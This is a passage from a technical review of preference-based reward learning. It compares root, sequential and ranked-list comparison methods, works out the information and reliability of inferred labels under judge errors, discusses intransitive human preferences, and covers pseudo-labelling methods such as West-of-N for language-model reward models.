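How much of the order matters depends on what the reward model is for. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, points out that choosing between candidates requires only their order. Training a policy requires more, because training pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including behavior it overrates.

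An error-free judge needs only 99 judgements to pick the best of 100 recorded attempts. Root comparison uses exactly that many, and a full ranking could take 474 more. To keep the good recordings and throw away the bad ones, dividing them into two groups is enough. *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) studies this problem and lets the user set how many items may end up in the wrong group. LiRE's ties are a similar compromise, since nobody has to order the items within a group.

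A full ranking also suits a fixed dataset better than an agent that is still learning. Early in training, most segments show poor behaviour, and ranking them precisely uses up judgements on movements the agent will soon abandon. Choi and colleagues found that the linear score function improved performance with PEBBLE, where the agent keeps practising, but they did not test the ranked lists there.

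With very few judgements, a full ranking can include only a few segments. Ten judgements are only enough to guarantee the order of five segments, which gives ten training pairs. Luu and colleagues start with ten independent pairs, which can cover 20 segments, and use a video model to find unjudged segments that resemble them. If one segment looks like the winner of a judged pair and another looks like the loser, the program labels the first as better. It considers 10,000 further pairs for walking and running tasks and 50,000 for arm tasks, and keeps only those with a clear enough match. These labels are guesses based on appearance, so they can be wrong even when all ten judgements are right, whereas every label from a ranked list is correct if the judge makes no errors and there are no ties.

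## How much new information is in an inferred pair?

An inferred pair adds no information about the judge's preferences, because its label follows by transitivity from the judge's answers. Root comparison produces more pairs than sequential or independent comparison, but its answers carry the least information about the order of the segments. Inferred pairs can still affect what a reward model learns, because they change how strongly training adjusts each score and often the number of training steps.

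### Counting in bits

Information theory measures an answer by how unexpected it is. An answer with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so an even chance gives one bit, a one-in-eight chance gives three, and a certainty gives none. One unlikely answer can therefore carry several bits. The one-bit limit for a yes-or-no question applies to the average over both answers, which reaches one bit only if the odds are even. The average is

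H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

Suppose ten segments arrive in random order and the judge makes no errors. In root comparison, the nth segment beats the best so far with probability 1/n, whatever happened earlier, so the averages for the nine answers simply add up:

H(1/2) + H(1/3) + … + H(1/10) = 6.2 bits

The first answer carries one bit, but the last carries only 0.47 bits on average because the tenth segment loses nine times out of ten. Nine independent comparisons carry 9 bits in total because each has even odds.

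The worked example was unusually informative because its two best segments came last. That sequence of wins and losses had a probability of one in 2,160, so it provided 11.1 bits of information. Even so, 1,680 of the 3,628,800 possible orders would fit the answers.

The table gives averages for 100 judgements, calculated under the same assumptions. The last row is for LiRE's method of sorting, without ties.

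| Method | Different segments | Training pairs | Bits about their order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Sequential | 101 | 143 | 91 |
| Root | 101 | 192 | 21 |
| Full ranking | 28 | 378 | 98 |

Root comparison gives nearly twice as many pairs as independent comparison but about a fifth of the information. A full ranking gives far more pairs and loses almost no information, because the comparisons in binary insertion have two nearly equally likely outcomes. Starting a new root-comparison tree after every ten judgements would raise the information to 66 bits and lower the number of pairs to 160.

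These figures measure only what the answers reveal about the order of the segments the judge saw, not how useful that order is for learning a reward.

### Does the model need the extra pairs?

Reward models learn by gradient descent, which reduces the loss in small steps and doesn't draw logical conclusions. This is a partial answer to the objection, because it gives the program a reason to supply those conclusions. But the model gives each segment a single score, so it can't score A above B and B above C without also scoring A above C. Once it predicts the asked pairs correctly, it therefore predicts the inferred ones correctly too.

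The inferred pair does change how hard training pushes each score. If all three scores start equal, the two asked pairs together push A up by 0.5 and C down by 0.5, and their pushes on B cancel. Adding the inferred pair, A over C, doubles the pushes on A and C if the loss is summed over the pairs, but increases them by only a third if it is averaged. The inferred pair's effect also fades as the scores move apart. When A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, each asked pair pushes with a strength of 0.27 and the inferred pair with 0.12.

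With enough training, the inferred pairs may make no difference. Hwang and colleagues assume in their proofs an error-free judge and a linear reward model, which multiplies fixed features of a segment by learned weights. In this setting, gradient descent is known to turn the weights gradually towards the direction that makes the smallest gap between a winner and a loser as large as possible. An inferred pair never has the smallest gap, because if A leads B by at least 1 and B leads C by at least 1, then A leads C by at least 2. Training on the asked pairs alone would therefore lead to the same reward model, apart from its scale.

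Real training stops much earlier, so speed matters. Hwang and colleagues prove that the loss on the training pairs falls fastest with root comparison, but their proof sets the number of training steps to the number of pairs divided by the batch size, so doubling the pairs doubles the steps. By the same calculation, the loss would fall even faster with ten copies of every asked pair. No experiment in the main text of the SeqRank paper uses the same number of steps for every method. This could matter a lot, since longer training alone clearly helped independent comparison in the LiRE experiments.

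A better argument for inferred pairs is that they give more weight to large differences. In the worked example of root comparison, the two segments are on average 2.7 places apart in the true order in an asked pair and 5.4 in an inferred pair. Early in training, the inferred pairs therefore help separate clearly good segments from clearly bad ones. A developer could get a similar effect by giving some asked pairs more weight.

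Root comparison collects less information, but that information may also be more useful. Its nine answers identify the best of ten segments, which accounts for 3.3 of the 6.2 bits. Nine independent comparisons leave nine winners, any of which could be the best of the 18 segments, so only one of their 9 bits helps identify the best one. An agent probably gains more from learning what good behaviour looks like than from learning which of two poor attempts is worse. This advantage comes from the choice of questions and would remain if the program discarded every inferred pair.

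### SeqRank's guarantee for linked pairs

Training pairs that share segments also complicate the theory. Standard guarantees about how well a model will do on new data assume that the training examples are independent. Hwang and colleagues prove a version that allows for links between them. With high probability,

expected loss on new pairs ≤ loss on training pairs + C · √((Δ + 1) / S)

S is the total number of training pairs, and C collects several other quantities. Δ comes from a dependency graph, in which each point is a training pair and a line joins two points if the pairs aren't independent, for example because they share a segment. Δ is the largest number of lines that meet at one point.

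Nine independent pairs have no lines between them, so Δ is 0 and the fraction is 1/9. In the worked example of root comparison, the pair of segments 10 and 9 shares a segment with 16 of the other 25 pairs, so Δ is 16 and the fraction is 17/26, or 0.65. For this part of the guarantee, the 26 linked pairs count as about one and a half independent pairs.

Root comparison looks better over many sessions, where a session is the batch of N judgements between two updates of the reward model. Pairs from different sessions have no lines between them, so S keeps growing while Δ stays limited by the size of one session. After T sessions, the bound shrinks in proportion to √(ln T / T) for both root and independent comparison. For sequential comparison, the limit on Δ grows slowly with T, so the bound shrinks in proportion to √((ln T)² / T), which is slower. Hwang and colleagues therefore rank root and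 independent comparison equally on this measure and sequential comparison below them.

The two methods have the same rate in T but depend differently on N. Independent comparison gives NT pairs with no lines between them, so Δ + 1 is 1 and the fraction is 1/(NT). For root comparison, the paper's lemmas limit Δ + 1 to about 2N and guarantee at least about NT pairs, so the fraction is about 2/T. N cancels out, so collecting more judgements in each session doesn't reduce the fraction. With 100 judgements per session, the fraction is about 200 times as large for root comparison as for independent comparison, and its square root is about 14 times as large. Using the average number of pairs instead of the guaranteed minimum would lower that 14 to about 10.

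C partly offsets this. Two of its components grow at most with the square of the number of segments in a session. A session has 2N segments in independent comparison and N + 1 in root comparison, so if the components grow that fast, C is about four times as large for independent comparison as for root comparison. The added term is still about 3.6 times as large for root comparison as for independent comparison.

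This doesn't prove that root comparison learns more slowly, because the bound is only an upper limit on the error and may be far too high. If C were the square of the number of segments, the added term for root comparison would take about 200 million sessions to fall below 1. In the test on a real robot arm, root comparison produced the most accurate reward model of the three methods. Hwang and colleagues expect to find a tighter bound, and they argue that reducing the training loss quickly matters more than the worst-case error on new pairs.

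### Overfitting to ranked answers

Linked pairs have caused harm in practice for language-model developers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI had people rank four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs. A ranking of nine contains 36, and the eight pairs of neighbours imply the other 28.

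When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting the training pairs at the expense of accuracy on new ones. Each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model could receive eight separate updates on the same text in one pass. The model, which had 6 billion parameters, also overfitted quickly when it trained on the same data more than once.

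The remedy was to keep each ranking together:

1. The model scores each answer in the ranking once.
2. A program uses these scores to calculate the loss for every pair in the ranking.
3. It averages these losses, so that the ranking counts as one training example.

A batch contained 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs, all contributing to the same update. The overfitting stopped, and accuracy on held-out comparisons improved greatly. The method also required less computation, because the model processed each answer only once. Lambert notes in his handbook that the averaging also prevents a prompt with many answers from dominating the loss simply because it produces more pairs.

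A ranking of nine answers can carry four times as much information as a ranking of four, 18.5 bits against 4.6. Averaging gives both rankings the same weight, while counting every pair equally would give the longer one six times the weight. Neither matches the information exactly, but the InstructGPT result suggests that repeated updates on the same answers can do more harm than giving long rankings too little weight.

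SeqRank could use the same remedy by treating all the pairs from one tree as a single example. This might help less, because robot reward models are much smaller networks and often train for hundreds of passes anyway. But these models can overfit too, as Kompatscher and colleagues suspected when they paired every clip in one group with every clip in another.

Some pairs in a human ranking reflect extra judgement. Choosing the best of three options gives at most 1.6 bits of information, while ranking all three gives up to 2.6. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* compared the two in simulated driving and spacecraft-landing tasks. Learning from the full ranking worked significantly better with both three and five options.

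### Fitting a ranking whole or in pairs

Splitting a ranking into pairs treats the pairs as independent events, although they come from one answer. Suppose A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0. The Plackett-Luce model gives the ranking A, B, C a probability of 49%, which is the 67% chance that A comes first times the 73% chance that B then beats C. Multiplying the Bradley-Terry probabilities of the three pairs gives 47%. The figures differ because independent pairs can also form a circle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Treating the pairs as independent gives the two possible circles a combined probability of 13%, although no ranking can contain one.

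Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed both ways of fitting rankings. They showed that, if the reward is linear and people's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, both methods approach the true reward as the number of rankings grows. Fitting whole rankings gives estimates with lower variance when the dataset is large, so it makes better use of the data. Their simulations matched this prediction.

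Other experiments have not shown a clear advantage for whole rankings. Lee, Yi and Oh tested both methods with an algorithm that chooses which options to show, and splitting the rankings into pairs gave better results. Splitting also reduced the computation needed to choose the options, because the program didn't have to average over all the rankings a person might give. The robot-arm tests in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* showed no significant difference between the methods. Zhu and colleagues' result doesn't conflict with either experiment, because it is about very large datasets and people who fit the model exactly.

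Lee, Yi and Oh also estimate how much a longer ranking is worth. Unlike earlier guarantees, their bound on the gap between the learned policy and the best one improves with longer rankings. It is proportional to

d / √(K · T)

where d is the number of features, T is the number of rankings and K is the number of options in each. Going from pairs to rankings of eight would halve the bound, or keep it the same with a quarter as many questions. A ranking of eight contains 28 pairs, but by this guarantee it is worth only about four pairwise questions. Lee, Yi and Oh also prove a lower limit on the error, proportional to d / (K · √T). Ignoring constant factors, this leaves room for a ranking of eight to be worth up to 16 pairwise questions, still well short of 28.

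The same idea applies to training language models directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng propose a framework that can learn from a choice among several answers or a ranking of the top few. Several existing pairwise methods are special cases of this framework.

### How the comparisons connect

The number of pairs also leaves out which items they connect. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies two properties that help a reward model order new pairs correctly. One is the margin, the difference between the true scores of two items. A large margin leaves room for error in the learned scores. The other is connectivity, which measures how well the comparisons constrain the scores of the items the model will be tested on.

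In the simplest case, the model can set each item's score freely. Connectivity then depends on the graph formed by joining the items that the judge compared. If the graph is in separate pieces, as with nine independent pairs of segments, connectivity is zero because nothing fixes the scores in one piece relative to those in another. Sequential comparison of ten segments forms a chain of nine links, with a connectivity of 0.10 on the standard scale used in graph theory. If the best segment is among the first two, root comparison also makes nine links, but they join that segment to all the others in a star, with a connectivity of 1. Root comparison infers no pairs in this case, so the star's good connectivity comes entirely from the questions put to the judge.

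Most reward models calculate scores from features instead of setting each score freely. A change to the model affects every score, so even independent pairs constrain one another. For a linear model, connectivity depends on how varied the differences between the compared items are. The 200 segments in 100 independent comparisons could therefore constrain the model better than the 101 segments in the same number of SeqRank comparisons.

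Poor coverage can be especially harmful once an agent starts to maximise the learned reward. Zhu and colleagues prove that a policy that picks the highest-scoring answer can fail even with a large dataset, because the reward model may overrate answers that the data hardly cover. They propose lowering the scores of such answers before training the policy.

Pukdee and colleagues tested their theory with 16 items and a small neural network. Connectivity was low when the losing items were nearly all very bad or nearly all very good. Accuracy was poor in those cases, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

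They then trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four language-model datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions and answers. The table shows connectivity to the test data, multiplied by 10,000, and the margins in the learned scores.

| Training data | Connectivity | Margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
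| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF did worse than the one trained on SHP, even though those two datasets have larger margins. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to low connectivity, since both datasets focus on safety and the test covers general instructions. UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test data. Accuracy differed by eight percentage points even though every dataset had the same number of pairs.

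## What happens when people judge wrongly or inconsistently?

If the judge makes no errors and calls no ties, every inferred label is correct. But people misread clips, change their minds and disagree with one another, and the reliability of inferred labels then depends on the kind of error. They are as reliable as direct judgements if people err mainly on close pairs, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, but less reliable if people err equally often on every pair. In root comparison, one mistake can prevent the best segment from ever becoming the root.

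### Errors on close pairs

Suppose A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model compares A with B and then B with C. Each answer is right 73% of the time. Both are right 53.4% of the time, and the program then correctly infers that A beats C. Both are wrong 7.2% of the time, and the program then wrongly infers that C beats A. If only one is right, the answers don't form a chain and the program infers nothing. So 88% of the inferred labels are correct (53.4 out of 60.6). The same judge would also be right 88% of the time when comparing A and C directly.

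The two figures match because the odds multiply:

exp(a − b) · exp(b − c) = exp(a − c)

B's score cancels, leaving the odds for a direct comparison of A and C. The same holds for chains of any length in sequential comparison.

The inferred label still can't replace a third answer, because it is wrong only when both of the other answers are wrong. All three labels are therefore wrong 7.2% of the time, but would all be wrong only 0.9% of the time if the judge compared A and C separately.

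### Errors on any pair

Suppose the judge gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, no matter how far apart the items are. The three items come in random order, so B is equally likely to be the best, the middle or the worst.

| B's true place | Chance | Correct inference | False inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between A and C | 1/3 | 81% | 1% |
| Best or worst | 2/3 | 9% | 9% |
| Overall | | 33.0% | 6.3% |

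If B is in the middle, two right answers give a correct inference and two wrong ones give a false inference. If B is the best or the worst, two right answers form no chain, but one wrong answer creates one, and the label inferred from it is as likely to be false as true. Overall, 33.0 out of 39.3 inferred labels are correct, or 84%, compared with 90% of direct answers.

For any error rate e, the share of correct inferred labels is

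(1 − e²) / (1 + 2e − 2e²)

With a 30% error rate this gives 64%, against 70% for direct answers.

Errors also increase the number of inferred pairs. In a long sequential comparison, a judge who tossed a coin for every answer would produce two training pairs per judgement, while a perfect judge would produce about 1.44.

### One mistake in a ranked list

Suppose a LiRE list has 15 items, numbered from worst to best, and a new item belongs just above the 11th. The judge first compares it with the 8th, in the middle of the list, and wrongly prefers the 8th. The search moves to the seven worst items, and even if every later answer is right, the new item ends up between the 7th and the 8th. That one mistake makes four of the new item's 15 labels false: the judge's own label for the pair with the 8th, and the inferred labels for the pairs with the 9th, 10th and 11th.

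The misplaced item can then cause later items to be misplaced too. The list now has 16 items, and if the program treats the 8th as the middle, the next new item is compared with the misplaced one first. Suppose the new item belongs just above the original 9th item. The judge correctly prefers the misplaced item, so the search moves to the bottom seven. The new item ends up below the original 8th and 9th items, even though the judge made no mistake about it.

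Most mistakes do less damage, because an error late in the search moves an item only a place or two. If the judge errs 10% of the time and the 15 existing items are in the right order, about one of the new item's 15 pairs would be wrong on average, or 6.5%. That is lower than the 10% for direct answers, though the judge has answered up to four questions to place one item. The figure would be higher if this judge had built the whole list, since some of the 15 items would be out of place.

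### One mistake in a root-comparison tree

In root comparison, a challenger that loses to the root is never shown to the judge again. If segments 8 and 10 swap places in the earlier example of ten segments, the best segment, 10, arrives fourth and is compared with segment 5. If the judge wrongly prefers 5, the program places 10 below it. Segments 6, 7 and 9 then become the root in turn, and the program infers that each is better than 10. The best segment is therefore labeled as the worse one in all four training pairs that include it.

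The mistake also raises the total number of pairs from 11 to 25, because a weaker root loses more often and each new root adds inferred pairs.

A root can also lose to a worse challenger. If a judge gets 10% of all answers wrong, the best of 101 segments will be the root after 100 judgements only about 9% of the time. In a long series, the root would change about once every four questions and would on average be better than 82% of the agent's segments. With a perfect judge, the root after 100 judgements would on average be better than 99% of them. A judge who errs mainly on close pairs would do less harm, because a clearly worse challenger would seldom win.

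### Tests with simulated mistakes

The B-Pref benchmark includes scripted judges with five different faults. Lee and colleagues give each judge only one fault so they can measure each fault's effect separately. They didn't test inferred labels, so the last column of the table is deduced from how each judge answers.

| Judge | Fault | Effect on inferred labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stoc | Chooses at random, with Bradley-Terry probabilities | As reliable as direct answers |
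| Mistake | Reverses 10% of answers | Less reliable than direct answers |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both segments earn too little | Missing answers break chains |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the rewards are close | Some inferred ties are false |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next | Consistent with the judge, including its bias |

The myopic judge counts a reward ten steps before the end of a segment at only 35% of its value. It still gives every segment a single score, so its preferences are transitive, and inferring more preferences from them extends its bias to more pairs.

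Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues. Both methods coped fairly well with ties and skipped questions. On a hard four-legged walking task, these were even more useful than perfect labels. Both methods often did badly with the two judges that give wrong answers, Stoc and Mistake. So the Stoc judge's answers can be harmful even though inference adds no unreliability of its own.

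*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tests LiRE by reversing up to 30% of a scripted judge's wins and losses and turning up to 30% of its ties into a win for one side. LiRE lost less performance than independent comparison as the error rate rose. On Lever Pull, a simulated robot-arm task, LiRE succeeded more often with 30% of answers reversed than independent comparison did with none reversed.

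This is encouraging, because inference handles errors worst when they are unrelated to the size of the difference. But Choi and colleagues report the results only as a graph and compare LiRE with just one other method. Both methods used the linear score function, so it can't explain the difference in their results, but LiRE's reward model may have trained for many more steps. The reversed answers were also random deviations from a true order, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a person's preferences can break transitivity even when every answer is sincere. The simulated tests of root comparison used an error-free judge, so they don't show how well the method works when the judge makes mistakes.

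### Can one person prefer A to B, B to C and C to A?

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes a sensible rule that leads to circular preferences. An employer cares most about intelligence but doesn't trust small differences in test scores. If two applicants' scores differ by more than one point, the employer picks the one with the higher score, and otherwise the more experienced one.

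| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

An employer may prefer job candidate X to Y and Y to Z based on experience, but Z to X based on intelligence. Sequential comparison would infer the label "X beats Z", which the employer would reject. Someone judging robots could have similarly circular preferences if they ignore small differences in speed and choose the smoother movement.

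Tversky tested the idea with five gambles. The first offered a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble had a slightly better chance of winning and a prize 25 cents smaller, and the last offered an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. Tversky showed each chance as an area on a spinner, so people couldn't calculate it exactly. He screened 18 students and kept the eight whose first answers suggested circular preferences. Over five weeks, each of them compared every pair 20 times.

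Six of the eight participants showed circular preferences: they chose A over B and B over C at least half the time, but chose A over C less than half the time. The result was statistically significant for five of them. The first participant chose each gamble over the next one between 75% and 85% of the time, but chose the first gamble over the last only 15% of the time. If a program had inferred from the neighbouring pairs that the first gamble beat the last, this participant would have disagreed 85% of the time. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their preferences obeyed it.

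Tversky chose both the gambles and the people to test whether reliable circular preferences could occur, not to measure how common they were. In a separate group of 36 unscreened students, 13 showed the pattern in a single session. Only six did when the gaps between the chances of winning were wider.

### A different view of the same answers

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that such results can come from people whose preferences are always transitive but change over time. In their example, a student offers an adviser a choice of two meeting places, and the adviser always picks the nearer one. The adviser teaches in a different building on each of three days:

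| Day | Places, from nearest to farthest |
|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C |
| Wednesday | B, C, A |
| Friday | C, A, B |

Over many weeks, the adviser chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. The combined choices form a cycle, although the adviser ranks the three options in a clear order every day.

Changing preferences of this kind can't produce every set of totals. If P(AB) is the share of times that a person chooses A over B, then

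P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1

For the adviser, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit. Someone who chose A over B and B over C 90% of the time but A over C only 30% of the time would score 1.5 and exceed it. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed data from Tversky and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found violations only about as often as chance would produce them.

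Even if people are rational in this sense, labels inferred from their answers can be wrong. If the program asks about A and B on one random day and about B and C on another, the inferred label for A and C will match the adviser's choice on a third day only 40% of the time. A direct answer about A and C would match 56% of the time. If the program asks both questions on the same day, every inferred label is correct for that day, so it is safer to finish a chain in one sitting.

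Later work suggests that some circles are real. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, also used special lotteries, designed to produce circles. They found that a circle could be the most common pattern, even after considering explanations based on transitive preferences that vary. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes violations of transitivity as relatively scarce, but recommends reporting the share of circular triples with any ranking built from pairs.

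### Judges who disagree with one another

If the adviser's three daily rankings belonged to three different people, a majority would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Pooling the preferences of consistent judges can therefore create a circular preference that none of them holds. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that no reward model can represent a circular group preference, because its scores can't form a circle.

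In this case, a Bradley-Terry model does best by scoring all three equally, which predicts 50% where the true figure is 67%. More data doesn't correct this error. Pukdee and colleagues trained models on simulated choices, some of which broke the Bradley-Terry assumptions. After 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points for those choices and 2.8 for choices that fitted the assumptions.

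*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes models that can represent circular preferences by scoring each pair of answers instead of each answer separately. Such a model may predict that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so transitivity no longer justifies inferring the label "A beats C" from the first two comparisons.

Judges also differ in care. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each person a reliability β and multiply every score difference by it. At β = 0 the person answers at random, and a higher β means the choices follow the scores more closely. Ignoring these differences can bias the learned reward. If one judge in five clicks at random and the others are always right, 10% of the pooled answers are wrong, even when the correct choice is obvious. A few careless people can therefore produce the errors that harm inference most. Giving each person a separate tree or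 list would limit the effect of these errors to the careless judges' own pairs.

### How consistent are judgements of model answers?

People often change their minds about text. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

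If each choice independently matches a person's settled preference with a fixed probability, 68% agreement implies that this probability is 80%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. At a constant 20% error rate, about 73% of inferred labels would be correct. The Bradley-Terry model would predict the lower agreement on slight preferences, but with so few comparisons the difference could be chance. People also reversed or dropped about a quarter of their strong preferences, which is hard to explain only by how close the options were.

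Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found similar instability in PRISM, where people also score answers out of 100. When the same person scored two identical or nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. These results overstate the problem for comparisons, because if someone's standards rise or fall for both answers in a pair, the preference between them stays the same.

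Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of these people had no preference to measure. They also found that in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the judges rated content 13 points less harmful on average. Because this error goes in one direction, collecting more ratings won't average it out.

There seems to be no published figure for how often one person's preferences between model answers form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes the lack of a curated dataset of such intransitive human preferences.

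Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, had three language models judge long answers to questions and measured how often their preferences formed a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. This happened in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. They counted only cases where the first two choices formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, so these rates roughly measure how often a model would contradict the inferred label, A over C. A judge who knew the true order but made random errors on 10% of comparisons would contradict the inferred label 23% of the time.

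Consistency is no proof of accuracy, however. GPT-4o matched the human choice only 69% of the time.

Circles may also be concentrated in a few difficult cases. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), model judges compared summaries of 30 documents. For every judge, the median document had no circles, and most circles came from a few documents with similar summaries.

### What the remedies cost

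The most direct remedy is to repeat questions. Suppose the judge answers each question twice, and a third time if the first two answers differ. With a 10% error rate, the majority answer is wrong 2.8% of the time, and about 95% of inferred labels are correct instead of 84%. But each question takes 2.18 judgements on average, so 100 judgements cover only 46 questions. With a 30% error rate, the majority answer is still wrong 22% of the time.

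These figures assume that the errors are independent. If someone remembers the first answer and repeats it, or always prefers the longer text, asking again won't help.

Root comparison needs fewer repeats, because the most damaging false inferences follow a challenger's win. The program could repeat a comparison only when the challenger wins, and replace the root only if the challenger wins both times. With a 10% error rate, this would add about 13 judgements for every 100 challengers in a long series. The root would then be better than 96% of segments on average, up from 82%. But a challenger that is better than the root would be rejected 19% of the time instead of 10%.

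A soft label uses a probability in place of a 1, which would treat the judgement as certain. At a 10% error rate, an inferred label would become 0.84 and a direct one 0.9, and training would stop pushing two scores apart once the model predicted that probability. Soft labels need no extra judgements if the developer already knows the error rate, but estimating it requires asking people some questions twice. If people agree with themselves on 82 of 100 repeated questions, the best estimate of the error rate is 10%, with a plausible range of roughly 5% to 15%. If errors fall mainly on close pairs, inferred labels need no more softening than direct ones.

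Dropping labels inferred from long chains also requires no extra answers from people, but it helps little. In sequential comparison with a 10% error rate, labels inferred from two answers are 84% correct, while those inferred from three, four or five answers are between 81% and 82% correct. Under the Bradley-Terry model, dropping long chains would hurt, because they usually link segments that are far apart in reward, and labels for those pairs are the most reliable.

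Other methods remove or correct labels that form circles. *ELSPR* (2025) filtered them out of the training data for a model judge. The judge's preferences became 13.8% less circular, but its agreement with people rose by only 0.6%. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrected circular labels, or gave them less weight, when they conflicted with a reward model based on human judgements. Labels from people and language models together reached 84% agreement on subjective questions, compared with 76% for people alone, but the whole pipeline contributed to that gain.

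Such filters find no contradictions in data from SeqRank or LiRE. Both methods infer the label that could complete a cycle of contradictory preferences instead of collecting it from the judge, so their training pairs always look consistent. To detect a contradiction, the judge has to be asked directly about some inferred pairs. With 20 such checks, a judge who errs on 10% of answers should contradict four or five inferred labels.

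If the contradictions come from conflicting criteria, such as speed and smoothness, Choi and colleagues suggest building a separate ranked list for each criterion. Two criteria require about twice as many judgements as one, and the developer still has to decide how to weigh them against each other.

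## Can generated text pairs stretch human judgements of language models?

A language model can write new answers or rewrite old ones, so developers of text models have more ways to make training pairs than roboticists have with recorded clips. Three methods start from answers that somebody has already compared. West-of-N generates new answers and has a model label them, RRM places old answers under prompts they don't belong to, and Crome has a language model edit old answers. Each method made reward models more accurate in its inventors' tests. However, many of the "human" preferences in these tests came from GPT-4, and language models judged many of the results.

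### The best and worst of 64 answers

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, use pseudo-labels, as SURF does for robot clips, but choose the pairs differently. The name is a blend of "worst" and "best". The method has five steps:

1. Train a first model on human judgements to predict which of two answers people prefer.
2. Take a prompt that has no judgement and have the language model write 64 answers to it.
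3. Let the first model find the best and the worst of the 64.
4. Add the two as a training pair, with the best labelled as preferred. The developer can drop pairs if the first model's prediction is too uncertain.
5. Train the final reward model on equal numbers of human and new pairs.

Step 3 is a knockout tournament in which a model makes every comparison. The first round has 32 comparisons. Finding the best answer among the winners takes 31 more, and finding the worst among the losers takes another 31. The total is 94, while comparing every possible pair would take 2,016.

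To test the method, Pace and colleagues trained the first model on half of a set of human judgements. For the other half, they kept the prompts but replaced the judged answers with West-of-N pairs. Accuracy on held-out human judgements rose by up to 2.3 points. According to earlier work they cite, doubling the number of human judgements adds only about 1 point. On a dataset of about 64,000 judged pairs of Reddit post summaries, the method therefore seems to save around 32,000 judgements, but a language model has to write about two million summaries.

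The next table compares ways of choosing the new pairs for the Reddit summaries. For the win rate, the reward model scored 64 summaries, and a separate model compared the highest-scoring one with an ordinary summary.

| Training data | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human judgements | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus pairs of two random answers | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus the best of 64 with a random answer | 69.5% | 87.0% |
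| The same, plus the best and worst of 64 | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Plain pseudo-labelling, in the second row, made the reward model slightly less accurate. Pace and colleagues suggest that West-of-N helps partly because its answers come from the language model that the developer is about to train, whereas the answers people had judged came from other models. But the random pairs came from that language model too, so choosing the best and worst answers must also matter.

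The separate model that decided the win rates was trained on held-out human judgements, but it agreed with people on only about 71% of the summaries. When the researchers repeated the procedure with answers from the improved language model, the gain in accuracy on human judgements shrank while the win rate kept rising. They attribute this to a better fit with the answers the model now writes. Given the automatic judge's limited agreement with people, it and the reward model may also have both given higher scores to certain features that people care less about.

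### Why extremes get safer labels

Suppose the quality of a model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1. On average, two random answers differ by a third, while the best and worst of 64 differ by 0.97. A reward model that often misjudges close pairs can still rank the best and worst correctly. SURF's probability threshold is also meant to prevent such mistakes, but it can only reject close pairs, whereas West-of-N searches for distant ones.

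Pace and colleagues give a guarantee for this. Let ε be the largest error in the first model's predicted probabilities, over all possible pairs. As the number of answers grows,

probability that the label is correct ≥ 1 − 2ε

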